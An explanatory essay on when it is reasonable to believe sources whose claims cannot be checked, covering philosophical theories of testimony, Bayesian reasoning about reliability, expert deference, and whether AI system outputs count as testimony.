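# Trusting sources whose claims cannot be independently checked, including AI systems

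## What does it mean to trust a source whose claims cannot be checked?

Most of what people know about the world comes from others, including parents, teachers, witnesses, doctors, newspapers and reference books. Some now comes from AI systems that answer questions. In the theory of knowledge, philosophers call statements from these sources testimony, and ask when it is reasonable to believe something because a source has said it. The question is hardest when the listener has no other way to find out whether the statement is true.

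When a doctor studies a recording of a patient's irregular heartbeat and tells her that she has premature ventricular contractions, extra beats that begin in the lower chambers of the heart, she cannot check the diagnosis because she cannot read the recording. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists a diagnosis like this one among the things he believed without having any evidence for them, along with the beliefs that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding.

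The patient trusts both the claim that her heart makes these extra beats and the doctor who told her so, whom she takes to know about hearts and to say what he thinks. She could easily trust one without the other. If she were a cardiologist, she could read the recording and accept the diagnosis while thinking poorly of the man who gave it. And a patient with every confidence in her doctor will doubt this diagnosis if she notices another person's name on the recording. Trust in a source can also be limited to particular matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as generally a three-part relation, in which one person trusts another to do a particular thing. The patient can therefore rely on her doctor about her heart and ignore his views on her pension.

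Since the patient cannot read the recording, she has to rely on the doctor for her belief in the diagnosis. Hardwig says that she has good reasons to believe that the doctor has good reasons to believe it. Her reasons concern his training, his hospital and what other physicians think of him. Hardwig argued that these reasons, though good, are not evidence for the diagnosis. The case for it gets no stronger when she learns that the doctor has evidence, and any chain of people relying on one another has to end with somebody who holds the evidence itself. He conceded in a footnote that others would count her reasons as evidence, but thought most of his argument would survive as long as they accepted that her reasons depend on the doctor's.

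### People and thermometers

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* counts any occasion on which one person tells another something as testimony, not just statements in court. C. A. J. Coady's 1992 definition, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, is narrower. It requires that the statement really be evidence, that the speaker have the competence or credentials to make it, and that the audience need evidence on an unsettled question. Critics have replied that a man who is incompetent on a subject still testifies when he makes claims about it, even if nobody should believe him. The wider sense is more useful for working out whom to believe, because the listener is trying to find out whether the speaker is competent, and Coady's definition assumes that he is. In the wider sense, testimony is a statement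 that a listener may believe because the source made it.

A source's reliability on a subject is the probability that what it says about that subject is true. For a person, this depends on both competence, the ability to get the matter right, and sincerity, the disposition to say what one believes. A doctor who misreads recordings lacks competence, while one who invents conditions in order to bill for treating them lacks sincerity, which more training will not fix. Either doctor may tell the patient the same thing with the same confidence.

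A thermometer can be reliable too, but it can't be sincere. Annette Baier, whose work the *Trust* entry discusses, distinguished trust from reliance by what happens when they fail. An alarm clock that breaks disappoints its owner, while a person one trusted can betray one. Most philosophers accordingly treat trust as reliance plus something else, such as goodwill, self-interest or moral commitment, though they disagree about which. A minority treat trust as only the judgement that relying on someone carries a low risk, which leaves no real difference between trusting a doctor and relying on a thermometer.

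For someone deciding what to believe, the important difference between testimony and perception is that people can lie. Paul Faulkner argues from this that beliefs based on testimony need more support than beliefs based on perception. Christopher Green answered that deceivers can also manipulate what we perceive by planting fake objects. A landlord who tampers with the thermometer in a cold flat would be another example. One could reply for Faulkner that deception is only an occasional danger in perception but a constant one in testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects that reply on the grounds that a testifier could be a reliable robot without free will, and that people sometimes speak without time to consider deceiving anyone.

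AI systems don't fit either description well. Like the doctor, they produce sentences, including sentences about how confident they are, but it is unsettled whether those sentences can be sincere or insincere. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) uses words such as "belief" only to describe how these systems respond, and leaves open whether they have beliefs. Reliability can be defined without settling either question, because it depends only on how often the statements are true.

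### Five obstacles to checking

A claim is checkable for a person if they could find out whether it is true without relying on the source. At least five things can prevent this.

Sometimes only the source can observe what it is reporting. When a patient says that her extra heartbeats feel like a thud in her chest, her doctor can record the beats but not the feeling. Whether this gives the patient any authority over the doctor is a separate and much older dispute.

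Very often the listener lacks the skill to check a claim. Hardwig believed in relativity physics but could not read the books and articles that supported it, because he had tried and failed to learn first-year calculus. He suspected that no amount of effort would change this. He distinguished several degrees of the problem. A person may not have done the inquiry, may be unable to do it, may be unable to judge someone else's results, or may not even understand them. He thought he could probably follow studies of the mass media's influence on voters but had no means of telling good ones from bad.

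Checking may also take too much work. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* quotes Coady's observation that many people have never seen a baby born or examined the circulation of the blood. A determined person could do either, but nobody can check everything of this kind. Hardwig made the same point about his own list of beliefs, saying he could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of them but not for all of them.

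Other claims cannot be checked because someone withholds the evidence. A drug company might announce that its new medicine worked in a trial but keep the patients' records to itself. Even a statistician with a free month would then be hardly better placed than anyone else to say whether the announcement is true.

Finally, a claim may be about the future. If the doctor says that the extra beats will not harm the patient over the next ten years, he may have excellent evidence about similar patients, but neither of them can check the outcome yet.

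Whether a claim is uncheckable therefore depends on who is checking it and when. A patient may have to take on trust a diagnosis that a second cardiologist with the recording could check in minutes. The patient could in principle become a cardiologist too. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, accepts that a novice could become an expert but sets the possibility aside, because time, cost or ability will usually prevent it before he has to decide.

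Claims also move between classes. The ten-year forecast becomes checkable after ten years. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an everyday example in which Mary says that Joan is in Arkansas, and then a postcard from Joan arrives from there. The belief now depends far less on Mary. Moving to another class does not always make a claim easier to check. If the drug company publishes its records, most readers can see the evidence but still cannot analyse it. And if a laboratory throws away a blood sample, nobody can repeat a test that any competent technician could have repeated last month.

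A listener who cannot check a claim may still be able to check its source. In one of Goldman's examples, a juror did not see the crime but can learn whether the witness was at the scene and how well the witness sees. In another, a driver sits in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone describes the passing traffic. He opens his eyes and finds that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. He loses his reason for believing the descriptions, even though he has learned nothing new about the cars that went by.

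It is less clear how far this works with experts. Hardwig thought that a patient who asks the right questions might catch an obvious quack, but would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion of incompetence. She can sensibly ask other physicians about her doctor, but then she is relying on those physicians.

### Following an argument and taking someone's word

How much a source's authority matters depends on what other evidence the listener has. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, imagines a listener who hears two equally surprising claims about rocks, one from a famous geologist and one from a fourteen-year-old delinquent. With nothing else to go on, the listener gives the first claim a probability of 90% and the second 10%. Both speakers then present full technical arguments, which are equally good and have references that check out. If the listener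 can follow the arguments, the geologist's advantage shrinks to almost nothing. But if one speaker gives a sound explanation and the other gives an argument full of unsupported steps, learning that they have the same credentials does little to make their claims seem equally likely.

Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry by the order of causes. When a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts come to believe it because they have met those arguments. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that good arguments exist, which a listener who already has the arguments does not need. He compares this to a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90% of the time that it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should think there is a 9% chance that the pavement is slippery. Learning that the sprinkler is on should raise that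 to 90%, and knowing that it is night then makes no further difference. In technical terms, the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

The source of an argument usually still matters after we have heard the argument. Yudkowsky himself points out that a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence the argument leaves out, and that some steps rest on judgement that takes decades to acquire. The listener also has to be able to follow the argument, and he says that technical arguments are "just impressive noises" to someone without the training. A mathematician may be able to check a proof that almost everyone else has to take on trust. Even readers who can follow a document's reasoning often have to trust the source for the facts behind it.

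Loi draws a similar line between verification, where we check a claim by inspecting it and the speaker's identity is irrelevant, and testimony, where the speaker's identity is evidence. A conservative policy institute that endorses a carbon tax may be acting against its own interests. That is a reason to take its word more seriously than that of a group everyone expected to endorse the tax, even if both give the same reasoning.

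The two questions are hard to keep apart in practice. Loi reports an experiment in which five AI chat systems and one automated evaluator rated the same policy arguments under different letterheads, producing 2,976 usable ratings. One of the systems, GPT-6 Sol, gave a national-security argument an average of 0.64 out of 1 when the named source was College Republicans and 0.36 when it was CODEPINK, an anti-war organisation. It scored a civil-rights argument almost the same under both names. A general preference for one organisation would have shifted both arguments' scores similarly, so the effect depended on the pairing of text and source. The written assessments Loi examined suggest that doubts about whether the organisation would really have made the argument affected the argument's score. The experiment does not isolate that mechanism, and it had no unsigned version of each text as a baseline.

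### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

The percentages in these examples are degrees of belief. A probability of 1 stands for certainty that a claim is true, 0 for certainty that it is false, and 0.2 for thinking it as likely as drawing one marked card from five. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which such a figure should change when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so that 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4:

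new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. When the evidence is a statement, the ratio compares how likely the source is to make the statement if it is true with how likely the source is to make it if it is false.

We can return to the patient, using invented figures. One in five people with her symptoms has the condition, so the old odds are 1 to 4. Her doctor gives this diagnosis to 95% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't, so the likelihood ratio is 19. Multiplying the old odds by 19 gives new odds of 19 to 4, or a probability of about 83%.

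Now suppose that the clinic earns money from treating the condition, and that in one case in five the doctor gives the diagnosis whatever the recording shows. He will then give it to 96% of the people who have the condition (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2) and to 24% of those who do not (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2). The ratio drops from 19 to 4, even though he reads recordings as well as before, and the patient should now think there is a 50% chance that she has the condition. If a source would say the same thing whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1, and its claim should not change anyone's belief.

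Whether a diagnosis is likely to be right depends on the starting odds as much as on the doctor. If only one person in a hundred with these symptoms had the condition, even the honest doctor's diagnosis would leave the odds at 19 to 99, a probability of about 16%. A source's reliability therefore has to be stated for a given subject, because diagnoses made with the same skill and honesty can be mostly right in one group of patients and mostly wrong in another.

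If a patient could follow the whole argument from recording to diagnosis, the argument would screen off the doctor's belief, meaning that learning of his belief would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The rule also uses a broader notion of evidence than Hardwig's. The doctor's word counts as evidence for the diagnosis simply because he is more likely to give it when the diagnosis is true.

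Real patients do not have these figures. Philosophers disagree about whether a listener needs such evidence before believing a speaker, or may start from belief and give it up only when something counts against it. If a patient does need evidence, every kind she might use raises difficulties. Other people may be able to check the doctor's claims, but it is unclear how much that helps her if none of them has done so. The doctor may have a good record on diagnoses that somebody did check, but this helps only if it carries over to those that nobody can check. One proven lie might make that record worthless or barely weaken it. When only the source can observe what a claim describes, it is hard to see how anyone could compile a record. Researchers can test some of this with AI systems by asking the same system thousands of questions with known answers and seeing whether its performance on them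 predicts its performance on the rest. In some fields, especially mathematics, a source can supply material that lets others verify a claim without trusting the source.

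## May one believe a source, human or machine, without evidence that it is reliable?

It is easier to see how much a listener may believe on a speaker's word alone when nobody can ever check the claim. A patient who doubts her doctor can ask another one, but suppose a ship sinks and only one sailor survives. He tells the captain's widow that her husband gave his place in the lifeboat to the cook. No other evidence of this exists, and none will ever be found.

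Reductionists think the widow may believe the sailor only if she has reasons to think him reliable. In the usual formulation, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those reasons must not rest on other people's word, and she must have no undefeated "defeater". A defeater is a reason to give up a belief, such as evidence that the story is false or that the sailor was drunk that night. Anti-reductionists keep the condition about defeaters but don't require positive reasons, so they think the widow is entitled to believe the sailor by default.

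### Hume's demand for reasons

David Hume wrote in 1748 that our confidence in what people tell us comes from "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony" and from seeing that facts usually match reports. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the reasoning this way: someone is telling me something; people like this have generally been right when they told me, or others, things like it; so this person is probably right now. Every step uses perception, memory or inference, so the support for believing testimony reduces to support from those sources.

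The main attraction of reductionism is that it rules out gullibility. Elizabeth Fricker, one of its leading modern defenders, gives the example of an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. A reader who has never heard of him has no evidence against him, but it would be odd if her ignorance entitled her to believe him. Jennifer Lackey, who rejects reductionism, gives another example. Someone sees aliens drop a notebook and finds what appears to be a report, in English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. She has no reason to doubt the report, but she also has no reason to think that the aliens use these words as we do or that they are being serious.

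Another argument for reductionism adapts Laurence BonJour's case of a man with clairvoyant powers. Most people agree that the man should not rely on his power if he has strong evidence against it. BonJour argued that he also should not rely on it if he has no evidence either way, and a reductionist can say the same about relying on an unknown speaker. Anti-reductionists generally reply that they do not share the intuition about the case with no evidence.

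The most common objection to reductionism is that nobody has checked enough testimony to support the induction. C. A. J. Coady pointed out that I might need Bill's word to confirm what Alice told me, and Carly's word to confirm that Bill can be trusted. I would then have to either rely on Alice again or bring in someone new. He also found several places where Hume, describing the experience that supports testimony, relied on other people's experience.

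James Van Cleve replied that he has personally confirmed thousands of statements, mostly by finding beer in the fridge or a restroom down the hall where someone told him it would be. He thinks it doesn't matter that these are a small fraction of what he has been told, as long as most of the statements he checked were true. The arithmetic supports him. If he had checked 2,000 statements drawn at random and found 1,900 true, he could estimate that 95% of everything people tell him is true, give or take about a percentage point, whether they had told him a hundred thousand things or ten million.

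But no one checks a random sample of testimony. Van Cleve's checks are about fridges and restrooms, while the sailor is telling a widow about her husband's death at sea. Fricker and Lackey both object that testimony is too varied for one induction to cover. Our friends, for example, may be very reliable about which music they like and much less reliable about politics.

Tomoji Shogenji has tried to show that we have more evidence that testimony is reliable. He argues that we rely on testimony whenever we form expectations, so each expectation that comes true adds a little support for the general credibility of what people say. A traveller who finds her train waiting at the platform she was told about has confirmed what she was told without trying to. This adds many confirmed statements to Van Cleve's list, but only ones that lead us to expect something, and the sailor's story doesn't lead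 the widow to expect anything.

Fricker's own version of reductionism avoids the general induction. She thinks the widow needs reasons to trust this sailor on this occasion, and has a duty to monitor him for signs that he is untrustworthy. The widow could ask whether he has been truthful in other matters, see whether he contradicts himself, and consider what he might gain by lying. These checks would tell her about the sailor rather than the lifeboat, but they would be enough to expose one serious problem, which is that a kind man might well invent such a story for a grieving woman.

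Critics say that this local version makes justified belief too rare. A visitor to a foreign city who asks a passer-by for directions seems entitled to believe the answer, though she knows almost nothing about him. Some philosophers also cite evidence from social psychology that people are bad at noticing when a statement is false, although others interpret the evidence differently. Young children would be in the worst position, because they have had no time to learn how often their parents are right. Fricker responds by exempting them from the requirement while they are developing. Van Cleve accepts the consequence and holds that children's trust is justified only in a practical sense.

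### Reid's right to believe

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, thought children's trust showed that this approach was mistaken. If we learned to trust others from experience, he argued in 1764, our trust would start weak and grow with age, but it is strongest in childhood, and experience restrains it. He concluded that nature disposes people to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and gives them some sense of when not to trust a speaker. We rely on our senses without first proving that they work, and Reid thought we have a similar right to rely on each other.

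A reductionist can accept all of this as psychology and still deny that children are justified in what they believe. Coady and Tyler Burge therefore looked for arguments that do not depend on human nature. Coady argued that nobody could understand a community whose members were usually wrong. A person learning what "rain" means has to hear the word mostly when it is raining, so if we can interpret people at all, much of what they say must be true. Shogenji replied that whatever experience allows a child to interpret words also gives her evidence that speakers are credible, so she has the reasons that reductionists ask for. Even if Coady is right, his argument supports trusting testimony only in general, since we could understand the sailor even if he had lied about everything that happened that night.

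Burge argues that a listener is entitled to accept an intelligible statement that someone presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. He reasons that an intelligible statement appears to come from a rational source, and that we can presume a rational source aims at the truth. The listener need not be aware of this argument to be entitled. She has to hear the words, but Burge compares this to seeing the marks on a page when following a mathematical proof. Eyesight gives the reader access to the proof but is not part of the case for the theorem.

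A more practical defence appeals to a default rule, described in an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that it is proper to accept an assertion in normal conditions unless one has a special reason to object. People seem to follow such a rule when they ask for the time, simple directions or sports scores. If the answers were usually wrong, they would get lost or miss their trains, and would presumably become less willing to believe what they were told.

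That is a good argument for believing directions, but not for believing the sailor. If he is lying, none of the widow's plans will fail because of it, and nobody's habit of believing sole survivors will be corrected. The same is true of any claim that can never be checked.

The lack of defeaters also means less in such a case. If a stranger says that a bridge is open and nobody contradicts him, that is some evidence that he is right, because drivers would soon complain if he were wrong. But no contrary evidence about the lifeboat will appear whether or not the sailor is lying. In Bayesian terms, the lack of contrary evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the widow's belief.

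Anti-reductionists have several replies to the charge of gullibility. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson say that a listener with a default entitlement must still be alert to warning signs. This view is so close to Fricker's that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the remaining disagreement may be over who can use the label "anti-reductionist". Christopher Green points to the law of fraud, where a victim's claim can fail because she ignored reasons to doubt the fraudster, but not merely because she had no evidence that he was honest. This shows that the distinction is workable, but it is weak evidence about what we should believe, because discouraging fraud gives courts a separate reason to protect trusting people.

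### Lackey's mixed view

Lackey requires the widow to have enough reason that believing the sailor is not irrational. This is less than reductionists demand, because Lackey also requires the sailor to actually be a reliable reporter.

The widow can probably meet her half of the requirement. She knows the sailor was aboard, speaks her language, and is plainly not joking. The person who finds the aliens' notebook has no such knowledge, so the view explains why the two cases seem different. But the widow will never find out whether the sailor meets his half. If two widows heard the same story, told in the same way, one from a reliable survivor and the other from an unreliable one, only the first would have a justified belief, and neither widow could tell which of them had it.

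It is tolerable for a theory of justification to include a condition that the listener can't check. If two people read the time from identical clocks, one of which has stopped, we don't say that both have learned the time. But a listener deciding whom to believe can apply only the half of the test that concerns her own reasons, and if the source's claims can't be checked, she will never be able to apply the other half.

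None of the three positions gives the widow grounds for much confidence. Hume's induction does not clearly extend to her case, Fricker's monitoring reveals a motive to lie, and the default entitlement loses most of its practical support. She may still reasonably think the story is more likely to be true than before she heard it, because the sailor would be more likely to tell it if it were true.

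### How much to defer

If a source is reliable, one must still decide what to do with one's own opinion. In Joseph Raz's account of authority, a directive replaces a person's own reasons for acting rather than simply adding to them. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) explains that Linda Zagzebski drew on this "pre-emption thesis" for her account of belief. On her view, when I recognise that someone is better placed than I am to get at the truth, the fact that that person believes something should replace my own evidence about it.

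The main argument for pre-emption is about track records. Suppose a doctor gets 95% of yes-or-no questions right, her patient gets 60% right on his own, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 41 questions in every 100, and the doctor will be right on 38 of those. The patient will be right 95% of the time if he always adopts the doctor's answer, but only about 83% of the time if he keeps his own answer in a third of their disagreements.

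So the patient should nearly always adopt the doctor's answer, but his own reasons can still affect how confident he should be. When he and the doctor agree, their answer has about a 97% chance of being right, and when they disagree, the doctor's answer has about a 93% chance. A patient who ignored his own reasons would be 95% confident either way. If he considered them, he would give the same answers with more accurate confidence, which could matter if he were willing to have a risky operation at 97% but not at 93%. A defender of pre-emption could reply that a good doctor has usually thought of whatever her patient has, so their errors are not really independent and his agreement adds very little. That is often true, but it depends on the case.

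Lackey argues that we should treat experts as advisers rather than authorities. An adviser's opinion is evidence, and may be very strong evidence, but the listener weighs it with everything else she knows. One of Lackey's reasons is that experts disagree. If each expert's word replaces my own reasons, I have no way to choose between two who contradict each other. She also worries about people in corrupt communities who have learned to trust the wrong authority. If they set aside their own reasons whenever he speaks, they can't use those reasons to discover their mistake.

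Hexsel defends a restricted form of pre-emption against Lackey. On this view, a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. He argues that this does not leave people at the mercy of predatory authorities. Any workable version of pre-emption needs some exceptions, such as a recording with another person's name on it.

The two approaches can give different answers in the sailor's case. He was there that night and the widow was not, so he is far better placed to know what happened. But suppose that in thirty years of marriage she never knew her husband to do an unselfish thing. If the sailor's word pre-empts her own reasons, she must set this knowledge aside, whereas if he is an adviser, she can take it into account and find his story less likely. The second approach seems better, because the sailor may never have known what sort of man the captain was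 at home.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks the same question about AI systems. He thinks some of them, whether or not they have beliefs, could be epistemic authorities in a narrow field because they are demonstrably more reliable there than their users. Pre-emption then looks attractive, since a system that reads X-rays doesn't get tired. But Lange argues that the usual objections to pre-emption become more serious. Users who know of a system's successes may assume it already accounts for everything they know. A doctor who replaces her own diagnosis with a system's output, without learning which features of the image produced it, no longer has any reasons of her own for the diagnosis. Lange also says these systems show no hesitation or self-doubt. That is truer of image classifiers than of conversational systems, which do express doubt, though it takes testing to find out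 whether they express it when they are likely to be wrong.

Lange proposes that users treat an authoritative system's output as a reason to weigh alongside their own. They should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- the claim lies outside the field in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI system disagrees;
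- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Outside these situations the user follows the system, so the proposal is closer to pre-emption than Lange's description suggests. The first condition matters most for claims that cannot be checked. Validating a system requires comparing its outputs with the truth. If nobody can do this for a whole class of claims, or show that results from another class carry over, those claims lie outside every validated field. Lange thinks that few current systems meet his standard even for checkable claims, and that narrow medical-imaging systems come closest.

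### Are AI outputs testimony?

The software in a heart monitor might print "premature ventricular contractions" under a patient's recording, and her doctor might have written the same words. Whether she is entitled by default to believe the printout may depend on whether it is the same kind of thing as the doctor's statement.

One answer is to treat a source's claim as an instrument reading. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses Edward Craig's distinction, adopted by Miranda Fricker, between informants and mere sources of information. We also ask whether informants are sincere, challenge what they say, and accept their retractions, which we don't do with a thermometer.

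Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's computational reliabilism, proposed in 2018, is the most developed account of this kind. They were writing about computer simulations, whose calculations are too long for any person to follow, and argued that a researcher may believe a result if the process that produced it yields true results most of the time. Evidence that it does can come from testing the program against known solutions and observations, checking whether the results hold when the assumptions change, and considering expert judgement and the past successes and failures of similar methods. Lange cites a related argument by Durán and Karin Jongsma that trust in medical AI depends on how reliable its outputs are and does not require us to see how the system works.

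This suits the heart monitor well, because it does one job and a hospital can compare a few thousand of its printouts with cardiologists' readings. It is harder to apply to a system that answers questions about anything. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) points out that such systems can do very well on one task and fail unexpectedly on a closely related one, without the user noticing the change. Calling "the process" reliable therefore means little until someone specifies which questions it covers.

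Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, thinks the instrument comparison is incomplete. When his car's navigation system announces that road 31 is closed, he comes to believe that very sentence, without having to work out what it indicates as he would with a dial. Yet the announcement is not testimony under the standard theories, which require a testifier to have intentions, be open to judgment as a rational and responsible agent, and be a possible object of trust. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated station announcements "fake testimony" for similar reasons, although she grants that passengers who learn that they are automated need not stop believing them.

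Freiman proposes a new category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions. The output must state something that could be true or false, a system must generate and deliver it with no other human directly involved, and it must seem to the listener like something a person would produce. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a thesis from Virginia Tech, objects that such revised concepts do little to settle the important questions, such as which systems to rely on. It recommends modeling AI systems as human testifiers while accepting that they are not. The objection is fair as far as belief is concerned, because a system that produced nothing but fluent falsehoods would satisfy all three of Freiman's conditions.

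Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, deny that AI outputs are testimony of any kind. They start from the widely held view that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do, and adopt Robert Brandom's theory that asserting something means taking on a commitment that others may ask one to defend. A person who says that a thing is made of copper, for example, is committed to its conducting electricity. Assertions can also commit a speaker to act. In Brandom's view, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire does not really mean it, because she has no idea that she ought to leave. If assertion involves responsibility, and machines cannot be responsible, then machines cannot assert anything.

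Brandom describes a trained parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" in front of red things. According to Sparrow and Flenady, AI outputs are like these squawks, and are worthless as evidence unless a human being vouches for them. They suggest that we overlook this because someone has usually vouched for a machine before we encounter it. For the heart monitor, this might be the manufacturer, a regulator or the hospital. But it may be unfair to hold these people to account for an output they could neither foresee nor check, which is why Sparrow and Flenady think the testimony gap can be "plastered over" but never closed.

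A machine's output can be evidence even if no one vouches for it. Brandom allows us to infer from a parrot's squawk that something red is there, because the two reliably go together. A person alone with the parrot for a week could learn this without anyone vouching for it. Sparrow and Flenady accept that she could form beliefs on that basis, and add that she would be responsible for doing so. They also accept that someone may vouch for a machine after observing over time that it is reliable, without being able to explain how it works. Their position on evidence is therefore close to Durán and Formanek's. The testimony gap adds an account of who has to answer when the machine is wrong.

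Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, reach a similar conclusion by way of sincerity. They rely on Bernard Williams, who argued in 1973 that a machine cannot be insincere. If its output differs from what its internal state would normally produce, it has merely broken down, whereas a person can lie without malfunctioning. But this assumes that the machine's designers wanted it to produce true statements. A clinic that earns money from treatment could set its software to report heart conditions too often, and the software would then mislead patients while working exactly as intended. Patients would have the same reason for caution as with a greedy doctor, even though the machine itself could not be insincere.

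### What a default entitlement would have to rest on

The label matters less than the reasons for believing speakers by default, and each reason depends on something about the speaker. Reid relied on people's natural disposition to tell the truth. People reading an AI system's output are still disposed to believe, but the system has only the tendencies its training gave it, and someone has to find out what these are.

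Coady's argument also fails to justify believing an AI system without evidence that it is reliable. The argument works for human speakers because we learn what words mean from people who mostly use them to say true things. An AI system's users learned their language from other people, so they would understand its sentences even if every one of them were false.

Burge's argument looks more promising, since these systems produce many intelligible statements, but he treats intelligibility as a sign of a rational source that aims at truth. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) denies that language models are such sources. It describes them as continuing text along learned patterns, often correctly, but without forming beliefs, weighing evidence or having a stake in the result. One could answer that developers train these systems to be accurate, which is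 a kind of aiming at truth. That may be right, but anyone who gives this answer is relying on evidence that the training worked.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) allows that AI systems may inherit the credibility of the people whose writing they learned from, but only where the corrections those people made to one another's claims survive the selection of text and the training. It predicts that general patterns will survive more consistently than information about who made a claim, where it came from and what counted against it. A listener would particularly want that information when assessing testimony.

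Accountability is the reason for trust that most clearly separates people from machines. Paul Faulkner argues that speakers have a reason to be honest because others depend on them and will punish dishonesty with a loss of reputation. Supporters of the "assurance view" go further and hold that a speaker who tells me something gives me a guarantee, which justifies my belief without being evidence. An AI system has no reputation it could care about losing. Its developer does, but usually none of the developer's employees has seen the particular answer a user receives, let alone guaranteed it.

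Two of Lackey's cases give good reason to doubt that sincerity or assurance matters this much. In the first, a creationist teacher teaches evolution accurately from the textbook without believing it, and her pupils seem to learn that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. In the second, someone overhears a friend telling you that the ice cream shop is open. The eavesdropper has received no assurance, but if she knows as much about your friend as you do, her belief seems just as good as yours.

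These examples help explain how people can learn from machines, but they do not show that people are entitled to believe a machine by default. The pupils are well served because the teacher's lessons reliably follow a sound textbook, and the eavesdropper because she knows something about the friend. Both cases depend on reliability, though they seemed to depend on sincerity. A listener who wants to treat an AI system the same way needs some reason to think it is reliable on the subject in question.

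Karnatak and colleagues argue that relying on a generative system is warranted only if the system, as well as being reliable, signals the limits of its competence, lets users inspect and contest the basis of its outputs, and treats users as people whose own knowledge counts. Letting users inspect and contest that basis is a demanding condition for claims that cannot be checked, and it is stricter than anything we usually ask of people, including doctors.

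Human speakers also lose part of their advantage when their claims can never be checked. The threat to reputation that Faulkner describes does little to deter a lie nobody could discover, so the sailor risks almost nothing by making up his story, and the widow has to rely on his conscience. Faulkner also describes a form of trust in which we expect a speaker to be moved by our dependence on him, but a sailor moved by the widow's grief might lie to her for that reason.

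A numerical example shows how much difference a default entitlement can make. Suppose a listener has no prior opinion on a yes-or-no question, and a source is either good on the subject, and right 95% of the time, or useless, and right half the time. If a default entitlement lets her start out 90% confident that a human speaker is good, she should give the speaker's answer a probability of about 90%. If she has no such entitlement for an AI system and thinks it equally likely to be good or useless, she need not ignore its answer, but should give it a probability of about 72%.

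She could close the gap quickly by testing the system on four questions on the same subject to which somebody already knows the answers. A good source is 1.9 times as likely as a useless one to get any particular question right (0.95 ÷ 0.5), so four correct answers in a row would multiply even odds by about 13 and leave her about 93% confident that the system is good on the subject.

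## What difference does it make that someone could check?

Few people would test an AI system on even a few questions before relying on it. Most of us seldom test our sources, but we often know that somebody else could. Someone who reads in a newspaper that a new drug lowers blood pressure will never run a trial of it. She may still find the claim easier to believe because other researchers could run one, and because she assumes she would hear if the drug failed.

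### Taking nobody's word for it

The Royal Society, a scientific academy founded in London in 1660, adopted the motto *nullius in verba* in its first charter in 1662. The Society takes the motto to mean "take nobody's word for it", and says its Fellows were determined to resist authority and to test statements by experiment. The phrase comes from a line of Horace, quoted in Wiktionary's entry *nullius in verba*, in which he says he is not bound to swear by the words of any master. Horace's position is narrower than refusing to believe anyone, since a person can learn from several masters without swearing allegiance to any of them.

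In the early years, Fellows could sometimes follow the motto literally. Robert Hooke oversaw demonstrations as the Society's Curator of Experiments, and Paulson (2026) notes in *Nullius in verba* that a visitor could bring a new telescope or prism and show everyone what it did. Hardly any modern results can be demonstrated in a meeting room, and Paulson says the motto seems hypocritical at first glance for a body that publishes journals.

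But the Society relied on people's word from the start, since it gathered much of its information by letter. Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, describes the historian Steven Shapin's argument that the early Fellows decided which reports to believe largely by asking whether the reporter was a gentleman. They supposed that a free man had no motive to lie and that a virtuous man would not want to, and anyone who openly doubted a gentleman's word suffered serious social consequences.

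In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, Karl Popper argued that scientific statements are objective because different people can test them. This rules out relying on one person's feeling of certainty, however strong, or on reports of experiences that only one person can have. Popper did not require anyone to have tested a statement before scientists accepted it, only that a test be possible. That may be enough for his purpose, which was to say what makes a statement scientific, but it is less helpful to a newspaper reader, because a testable statement can still be false.

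In 1942, the sociologist Robert Merton described "organised scepticism", the practice of withholding judgement until the evidence is in, as one of the norms of science, along with a duty to share results. He also thought that fraud was very rare in science, and he attributed this to scrutiny by fellow experts rather than to scientists' good character. If he was right, the practice of checking could make even unchecked claims more trustworthy, because the people who made them knew that someone might check them.

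### Hardwig's ninety-nine authors

Hardwig thought that scientists were often in the same position as his patient who could not judge her own diagnosis. His main example in 1985 was a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and separate groups then analysed different parts of it. No one could have done the whole experiment alone, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in the paper. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or only the community as a whole knows the result.

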